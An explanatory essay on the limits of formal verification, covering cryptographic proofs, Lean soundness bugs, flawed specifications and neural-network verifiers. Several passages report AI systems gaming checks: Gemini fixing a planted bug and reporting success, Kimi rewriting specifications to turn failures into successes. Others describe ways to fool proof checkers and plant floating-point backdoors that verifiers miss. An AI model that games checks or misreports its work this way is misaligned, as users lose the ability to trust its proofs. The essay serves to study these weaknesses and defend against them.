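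A harness limits this proof much as it limits the proofs about the 123 libraries. Signal's real app might call libsignal in an order that the harness never uses. But the Signal result is much stronger in one respect, because the DeepMind team specified security properties. A program that never crashed but sent every message unencrypted would satisfy the libraries' theorem.

The proof also assumes perfect cryptography, which in such proofs usually means that an attacker without the key can learn nothing from an encrypted message and cannot forge one. Real ciphers are, at best, too hard to break with today's computers and mathematics. The assumption is sensible, because nobody knows how to prove that practical ciphers are secure without assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. But a mathematical advance against one of Signal's ciphers could expose messages without contradicting the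 theorem.

Reports differ on the length of the proof. Kohli and Chaudhuri give it as over three million lines of Lean, Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, as 6 million, and EconoTimes as about 6.5 million. The higher figures are consistent with the first, and may include lines that tools generated automatically, as xv6's total did. The difference matters little, because the length of a proof does not indicate the strength of its theorem. Anyone can examine the theorem, as DeepMind has published its files on GitHub, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026).

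Some of the coverage overstated what DeepMind had proved. Ferreira's (2026) headline, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, suggests that the whole protocol now has a proof, but Ganglani warned readers that DeepMind had not shown Signal to be free of bugs.

### When a secure handshake was not enough

A protocol with a proof of cryptographic security can still be open to attack, as happened with Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that contradicted neither conclusion but let people nearby decrypt Wi-Fi traffic.

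The attack uses the third and fourth messages. The device installs the key when it receives the third, then sends the fourth as confirmation. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third message again, so an attacker can cause a resend by blocking the confirmation. The device then installs the same key again and resets the counter it uses to number its packets.

This is disastrous because the encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits calculated from the key and the packet's number. Let s be that stream. If two packets p and q have the same key and number, their encrypted versions are p XOR s and q XOR s. An attacker who combines these gets

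(p XOR s) XOR (q XOR s) = p XOR q,

since the two copies of s cancel. Anyone who can guess p, which is often a routine message with predictable contents, can then work out q. The attacker never learns the key.

The attack was even worse on some Android and Linux devices. Their software erased its copy of the key after installing it, which is normally good practice, so when the attack made the software reinstall the key, it installed one consisting entirely of zeros.

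The 2005 proof was correct about the messages in the handshake, but its model did not include the step where a device installs the key. A proof about the device's machine code would have to include that step, because the instructions that reset the counter are part of the program. To expose the attack, the specification would also have to require that a device never reuse a packet number with the same key, or state a secrecy property for the packets. Proofs about implementations make it harder to leave out steps of a program, but people still have to decide what an attacker must not learn.

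Verified cryptographic code can also fail in the parts that depend on the processor. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a library with proofs for much of its code, could produce different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. On Arm processors that lack an instruction the library uses for hashing, it ran substitute code that the proofs did not cover, and that code calculated the wrong result. Libcrux's maintainers corrected the error.

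A machine-code proof might not have caught this either. When a program chooses its code according to the processor, a proof that assumes one particular processor covers only the code chosen for that processor. Zellic's theorem has this restriction. A proof that assumed a processor with the hashing instruction would miss Valsorda's bug, even though the faulty substitute was in the same executable.

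### Whether to call software "verified"

Keles argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead specify the system, the properties verified, and the proof's assumptions.

Part of the argument depends on how tests differ from proofs. A failed test shows that a bug exists and produces a report that someone else can use to reproduce it. A proof makes a claim about all cases, so one mistake in a definition or model can undermine the whole claim.

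Keles thinks the phrase used to do less harm because few systems had earned it. When researchers called CompCert or seL4 verified, others could assume the theorems were not trivial, because reviewers had examined the work, other researchers had built on it, and the verifiers had reputations to protect. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Reviewers can't examine that many theorems as closely as they examined seL4's.

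Some software also has no complete specification to verify it against. A database has a fairly clear mathematical description, but whether a user interface is good is partly a matter of taste. One can prove particular facts about an interface, such as that a button always responds, but together they do not prove that the interface is correct.

In 1989, Cohn similarly asked anyone who called a device verified to say at what level. Keles asks for more, and the two 2026 projects show why that is necessary. Keles credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating their limitations and what they trusted. Yet "Claude verified cJSON" would mislead nearly every reader. "Claude proved that one of cJSON's fuzz tests ends normally on every input under 64 MB, in a model of RISC-V and Linux" is clumsy, but a programmer who uses the other 93.5% of cJSON's functions can tell from it that the proof may not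 help them.

Precise wording isn't enough, though, as the confusion over IronFleet's "linearizability" showed. Readers also need to know what the named property means. Still, naming the property is more helpful than just saying "verified", because readers can look it up.

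## Wrong specifications and false proofs

Even a precise claim about what a proof establishes can be wrong if the proof checker accepted a proof of something false or the formal statement doesn't mean what its readers think. Both problems matter more now that AI systems write proofs too long for anyone to read, since an AI rewarded for finished proofs may learn to exploit either one. Researchers have used AI to look for faults in the checkers. In 2026 Tristan Stérin had AI agents try to derive a contradiction in Rocq and Lean, and that summer others found a series of soundness bugs in Lean.

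### How one contradiction proves everything

Suppose a checker accepts proofs of both P and its negation, and let Q be any other statement. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Q could be "this kernel never crashes" or its opposite, so anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove any statement. Theorems whose proofs don't use the contradiction are unaffected, but the checker's approval no longer distinguishes them from the others.

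Rocq has had such bugs for years. The January 2026 essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counted 74 closed and 9 open reports of false proofs in Agda, a related proof assistant.

Most faults in a proof assistant can't produce a false theorem, because a relatively small program inside it, the kernel, rechecks every step of the finished proof. Search tools and AI agents work outside the kernel. Agents wrote more than a million lines of Rocq for xv6, and an invalid step anywhere in them would have made the check fail, provided that Rocq's kernel was correct and nobody had tampered with it.

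### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug in Lean on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

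The disproof worked because Lean's kernel did not check one part of an unusual kind of definition, so an ill-formed expression there went undetected, as Lean's creator explains (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). This was a programming mistake, and the logic that the kernel implements was sound. An honest user was unlikely to trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source text would have rejected the expression. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

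Nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, also accepted the proof. It checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the original kernel accepted. He thinks the underlying problem is that Lean's kernel does too much, although he acknowledges Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because an attacker needed two different bugs.

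A second checker makes an attack harder, but by less than it would if the two failed independently, because people implementing the same complicated rules can make the same mistakes. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the Collatz bug along with the official kernel's method. Lean's release notes describe a later fix for another false proof, which nanoda had also accepted.

Patrick Hulin found another bug that summer with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for version 4.32.1 from Lean (2026). By 10 August, the developers had fixed five soundness bugs and a sixth possible one, including Hulin's and Kumar's.

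In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a new Lean kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a mathematical structure in which all of it is true. A contradiction is true in no structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one, assuming set theory is itself consistent. The argument is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

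A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the compiled program go wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation refines the original algorithm. A false proof would now probably be accepted only if there were one fault on the Lean side and another on the Rust side. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so extra checking takes little time.

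### Misleading proofs that a correct kernel accepts

A kernel checks only that a theorem follows from its axioms, so someone who adds a false axiom can prove anything. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny Lean file that appears to prove a theorem mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. The file uses an option that runs compiled code to do a calculation and records the answer as an axiom. For one function on text, the compiled code disagreed with the function's logical definition, so Lean could prove both that a piece of text was empty and that it wasn't.

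The security firm reported this, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Even before the fix, anyone could have detected the trick by having Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. Lean's reference manual lists three standard axioms, and the fake proof depended on a fourth. The same list also shows whether the proof, or any result it relies on, uses "sorry".

Altered notation is harder to notice. The proof assistant ACL2 lets users turn on a mode in which they are responsible for soundness, and the January essay shows a "proof" in this mode that 1 + 1 = 3, where the plus sign no longer means addition. A Lean metaprogram can change what the word "theorem" does, so that the kernel checks a different statement from the one the reader sees.

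A theorem can also be vacuous because its assumptions can never hold. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which an AI system had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's version required x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the wrong answer became provable. Trying to prove that some x satisfies the assumption would have exposed the problem.

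Finally, the proof may be about a simplified copy of the program. In an experiment for the January essay, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to test a sorting program containing a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the mistake while copying the program, tested the copy and reported success. Tolmach and Klaus describe a more realistic case, in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd implements the Raft protocol. Claude produced essentially the textbook description from the original Raft paper. On such tasks, leading language models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. One remedy is to run the formal model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. A mechanical translator is better still, because fixing one of its rules fixes every translation that uses the rule.

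Mathematicians have a similar problem when an AI translates a written proof into Lean. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. Such a proof can still establish its theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

### What a sorting program has to do

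Sorting is the standard example of an incomplete specification. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program may always return an empty list. The obvious repairs are also too weak, as the input 2, 1, 2 shows:

| Requirement | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order, with the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same length and the same set of values | 1, 1, 2 |

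The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Write count(v, L) for the number of times v appears in the list L. Then for every value v,

count(v, output) = count(v, input).

Together with the requirement about order, this leaves 1, 2, 2 as the only correct output. For more complicated data, even this specification can allow more than one correct output. A program that sorts emails by date may put two emails from the same day in either order, although a user might expect them to keep their original order.

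Planting errors, as Fonseca and colleagues did in IronFleet, would reveal each of these weaknesses, because the verifier would accept a program that gives the wrong output.

Real specifications contain mistakes as well as omissions. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two bugs in the mathematical specification that libcrux, the partly verified cryptography library, uses for the encryption standard ML-KEM. It also reported a bug in a proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with libcrux's developer, Cryspen, so its account isn't neutral.

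Running a proof through more checkers doesn't reveal that its theorem is misstated. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it in Lean, where subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. In effect, the statement required (p + q) − n to be zero instead of p + q to equal n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even number from 6 upwards, since 6 − 20, for example, counts as zero. Six different kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem is true.

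### A bug in a program "proved correct"

Gopinathan's article *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) is more reassuring than its title, which suggests that a proof had failed. The program was lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any data under one gigabyte.

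Gopinathan removed the proofs and documentation so that they would not influence Claude, then had it attack the program. Claude ran almost 106 million tests and found two bugs, neither in the proved code.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that compiled Lean programs rely on. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, a sum overflowed and the runtime reserved a tiny block instead. The program could then write past the end of that block. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader used the size stated in a ZIP file without checking it against the file itself, so a 156-byte file could make it run out of memory and crash.

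Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code despite many tests. But opening a ZIP file runs the archive reader and the runtime as well as the decompression code. In June 2026, Lean (2026) still summarised the project in slides by saying that an AI had "proved the code correct".

### Specifications written by AI

If AI systems could write reliable specifications, people would have less to check. CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, tests whether they can. For each problem, an AI reads a description in English and writes a specification in Lean, then tries to prove it equivalent to one that a person wrote. It also has to write a program and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, AI systems completed the whole process for only one problem.

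*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The table counts a success if any attempt succeeded, and Claude had an extra round of attempts.

| Model | Specifications judged valid | Proved equivalent to the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) |

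The gap is large mainly because 80 of the 161 human specifications were wrong. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For a program that finds the largest number in a list, "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest number" is impossible to satisfy when the list is empty. The specification should require the result to be the largest number only if the list is non-empty. Another 13 descriptions were ambiguous.

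The validity figures are less certain than the count of human errors, all 80 of which CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted. When an AI specification failed the equivalence test, an agent running the same model decided whether it was still a reasonable reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but no independent reviewer checked them.

The problems were also short and simple. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

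A formal comparison of two specifications can be empty too. CLEVER treats P and Q as equivalent if

for every program f, f satisfies P on all inputs exactly when f satisfies Q on all inputs.

Two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent, however different their requirements are. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification.

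A finished correctness proof also doesn't show that the specification is right. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct for 34 problems in which the human-written specification, or a definition the specification used, was wrong. Property-based testing, which tries specifications on generated data, had flagged only 18 of the 161 problems.

Kimi sometimes made its task easier by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting a specification it was supposed to leave alone. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes, so the researchers added a program that detected the changes and restored the original text.

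### Defending against a dishonest prover

Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for detecting such changes in proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox so that metaprograms can't interfere with the check. It then exports the proof and checks that it proves the same statement using the same definitions, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

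This prevents most of the tricks described above. According to notes from Lean (2026), only two of the six confirmed or possible soundness bugs fixed by 10 August, including Kumar's, could get past the comparator when it used the official kernel alone. But the tool only helps if people use it, and in November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

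The comparator also can't check whether the user's statement is right. It can accept a useless answer if the user leaves a definition for the AI to fill in. Suppose the user wants to know whether a conjecture is true, and asks for an answer A and a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to A. The AI can define A as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial.

One reader of the January essay therefore writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are accidental. This is sensible when an AI has a reason to cheat. But half of the human-written specifications in CLEVER were wrong, so theorem statements written by people need testing too.

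The essay argues that proof assistants are not built to withstand an adversary, and that users should treat AI systems as adversaries. The same reader replied that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort and that a robust version was possible in principle. The reader also knew of no holes in the kernel at the time, but the summer's discoveries showed that it had some. Still, the quick repairs and the verified kernels support the reader's main point that developers can fix the checker. A better checker can't fix a theorem that leaves out what users need, and the essay counts writing and validating specifications among the main problems still to solve.

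In September two researchers bet $256 on the question in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. They disagree about whether, within a year, an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass the comparator and mislead experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI. One thinks this will happen because training AI systems on Lean proofs will teach them to deceive the checker and its users. The other thinks people will notice a false proof, because the exported proof can't run code and experts can examine it in many ways. For example, writing the faulty Collatz definition back out as ordinary Lean source immediately produces an error. But this researcher admits to having thought little about misstated theorems, which would also count.

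## ACAS Xu: proving input–output properties of neural networks

A person or an AI system wrote the code in verified kernels, compilers and libraries to follow a design. A neural network is a long formula containing thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. seL4's verifiers could ask its programmers why an operation was safe and turn the answer into an invariant. Nobody can explain most trained weights in this way, so network verifiers usually treat the whole network as a formula and use automatic tools to prove how its outputs depend on its inputs.

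A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If the sum is positive, the unit is active and passes the sum on unchanged. If the sum is negative, the unit is inactive and passes on zero. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to one linear formula whose output would be easy to bound.

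### Advice for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so they could give bad advice between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that the networks never give such advice. The networks have been a standard test for verifiers since then.

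Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

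One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". Write ρ for the distance in feet, θ for the intruder's direction and ψ for its relative heading in radians, and v and w for the aircraft's and intruder's speeds in feet per second. The property is

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960,

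then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

This property is weaker than it may sound. A network that always advised a weak left turn would satisfy it, even when turning left was a bad idea. The property also doesn't apply when the intruder is only 1,400 feet away. Proving that the advice keeps the aircraft apart would require a model of how they move.

### What Reluplex found

Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds. The algorithm is based on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It treats each unit's sum and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU formula, and then corrects them. If it has to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.

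| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
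| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Particular advice in particular situations | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the plan was to correct it by retraining. In both cases the tool showed only that the network and the specification did not match, and people had to decide which was wrong.

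Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the network's inputs could change its advice. At one of the five points they tried, they found such a change when each input could move by up to 0.05, and proved that none existed within 0.025. Checking larger changes took much longer. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

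### Why some networks are hard to verify

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. One can easily check a suspected violation by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c".

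The proof turns any such list into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so "not c" becomes 1 − c. For a clause with three terms p, q and r, the network calculates

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)).

If at least one term is true, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. If all three are false, the result is 0. The network adds the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. (Real networks accept fractions as inputs, so the full proof adds units that force each input close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

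This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out fast proofs about the networks people actually train, just as Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs.

### A proof by splitting

Consider a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. This is true because y is the absolute value of x and can't exceed 1.

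The simplest method calculates an interval for each unit. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x and so can't both be 1. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Albarghouthi says that methods of this general kind "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

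Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

One split was enough here because it settled both units. In general, each unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks with only 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active.

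### Avoiding most splits

Newer tools start with a better way of calculating bounds, called linear bound propagation. They bound each ReLU between straight lines in place of constants. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the line through the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these gives

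y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, so the claim follows without any split.

Any line az with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so it can serve as a lower bound. Choosing a = 1 for the first unit and a = 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y ≥ −1. Choosing the same slope for both gives y ≥ 0, the best possible bound. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten its bounds.

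Larger networks usually still need some splits. In a method called branch and bound, the tool divides the problem in two, calculates new bounds for each half, and discards any half where the bounds prove the property. It keeps dividing the remaining pieces until it has proved the property for all of them, found a violation or run out of time. GPUs can calculate bounds for many pieces at once.

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a yearly contest between verifiers. The contest's ACAS Xu test applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other properties to one network, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and many of the problems took only two or three seconds.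 On property 1, Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network, counting only the networks it managed to verify. Some of the speedup is due to faster hardware.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, called single precision, the next number after 2^24 = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The computer rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24, so

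(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers both results are 1. A network's units add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On a GPU it can even change from one run to the next. The same network can therefore give different outputs on different machines. The textbook proof of binary search had the same kind of gap, because it assumed that integers had no maximum size.

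Verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee correct answers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard later used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted robustness results from the verifier MIPVerify, and to get wrong results from CROWN, a bound-propagation method.

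A careful verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its interval always contains the real-number output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that the interval can still miss the output a computer produces. Suppose a verifier adds the numbers above in the order (2^24 − 2^24) + 1. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 1. A computer that adds them in the other order gets 0.

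To show that this could matter, Szász and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. One backdoor contained a unit that calculated (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The network read 98.11% of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the backdoor changed its answers and accuracy fell to 0.11%. They also built a version that failed only in 64-bit arithmetic.

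Other backdoors depended on the order in which numbers were added. With PyTorch, a widely used software library, one of them made the network fail on a GPU when it received one image at a time, but not when it received ten at once.

The researchers then tried ten verifier set-ups, including several versions of CROWN. All ten detected the backdoor that depended on the number of images. Six missed a second one, which took effect in only one of the eight environments tested. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision and a third order-dependent one, although the latter took effect in none of the environments.

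These attacks require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter most to people who verify networks from sources they don't trust. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, which matters when two scores are almost equal. But Szász and colleagues cite other researchers who produced misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations, without any backdoor.

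One remedy is to fix the precision and order of every operation on the machine that runs the network. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are then correct if the verifier follows the same order. However, *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural-network computations, notes that making GPU calculations reproducible reduces performance and takes engineering effort. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which all numbers are multiples of the same small step and the rounding error has a known limit. Researchers are also developing proofs about the rounded calculation itself, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Even these proofs hold only if the weights in memory stay the same, and a Rowhammer attack can change them.

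Rounding also makes it hard to judge the verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another had its refutation accepted. Since 2026, the counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample as evidence against tools that claimed a proof.

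### What verifiers can handle

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, compared with eight teams in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. A solved problem is one where the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. These are some of its results:

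| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard verification is. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify because they multiply input-dependent values together and use more complicated functions than ReLU. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and the team that proposed them simplified their design to make verification easier.

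Researchers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition, which classifies small photographs into ten categories, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks can label well over 90% correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier can prove that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.2% of images correctly, and a verifier can prove that the label stays correct under changes of that size for 35.5%.

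A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. This isn't convincing, because the benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would probably have got a perfect score too. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Some benchmarks are designed to catch such mistakes. One turns 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks, using ideas from the proof of NP-completeness. A deliberately simple verifier got 14 of the benchmark's 100 problems wrong. Another benchmark hides counterexamples that ordinary searches are likely to miss. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track was on this benchmark. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems and had no such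 answers.

Even the best verifiers are large, complicated programs that users have to trust. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a proof with every claim that a property holds. A small program could then check the proof, much as a proof assistant's kernel rechecks an AI agent's work.

Results on language models are much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends bounds to trained transformers the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current language models. It aims to show that findings about a network's internal parts, such as which word one part gives the most weight, hold for a range of similar inputs, not just one sentence. This is a much weaker result than a proof that a chatbot's answers are safe.

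### Small changes and harmless answers

"No small change to this image alters the label" is easy to write down. Let x* be the original image and c the label the network gives it. Let ε be the largest change allowed to any value in the image, and write f_k(x) for the network's score for label k. The property is

for every image x, if |x_i − x*_i| ≤ ε for every i, then f_c(x) ≥ f_k(x) for every label k.

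This formula requires only subtraction and comparison. If x* is a picture of a cat, nobody has to define what a cat looks like, because the property compares the network's answers with each other. But a network that labelled every image "cat" would also satisfy the property. To measure accuracy, people also have to supply the right labels for the test images.

It's harder to specify an input like "a camera image of a car ten metres ahead". One benchmark in the competition involves a network that estimates the distance to a car from an image, and a second network that generates such images from a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier tries to prove that the first network estimates the distance correctly for every image the second can generate from inputs within certain ranges. The proof wouldn't cover a car in fog if the second network can't generate one.

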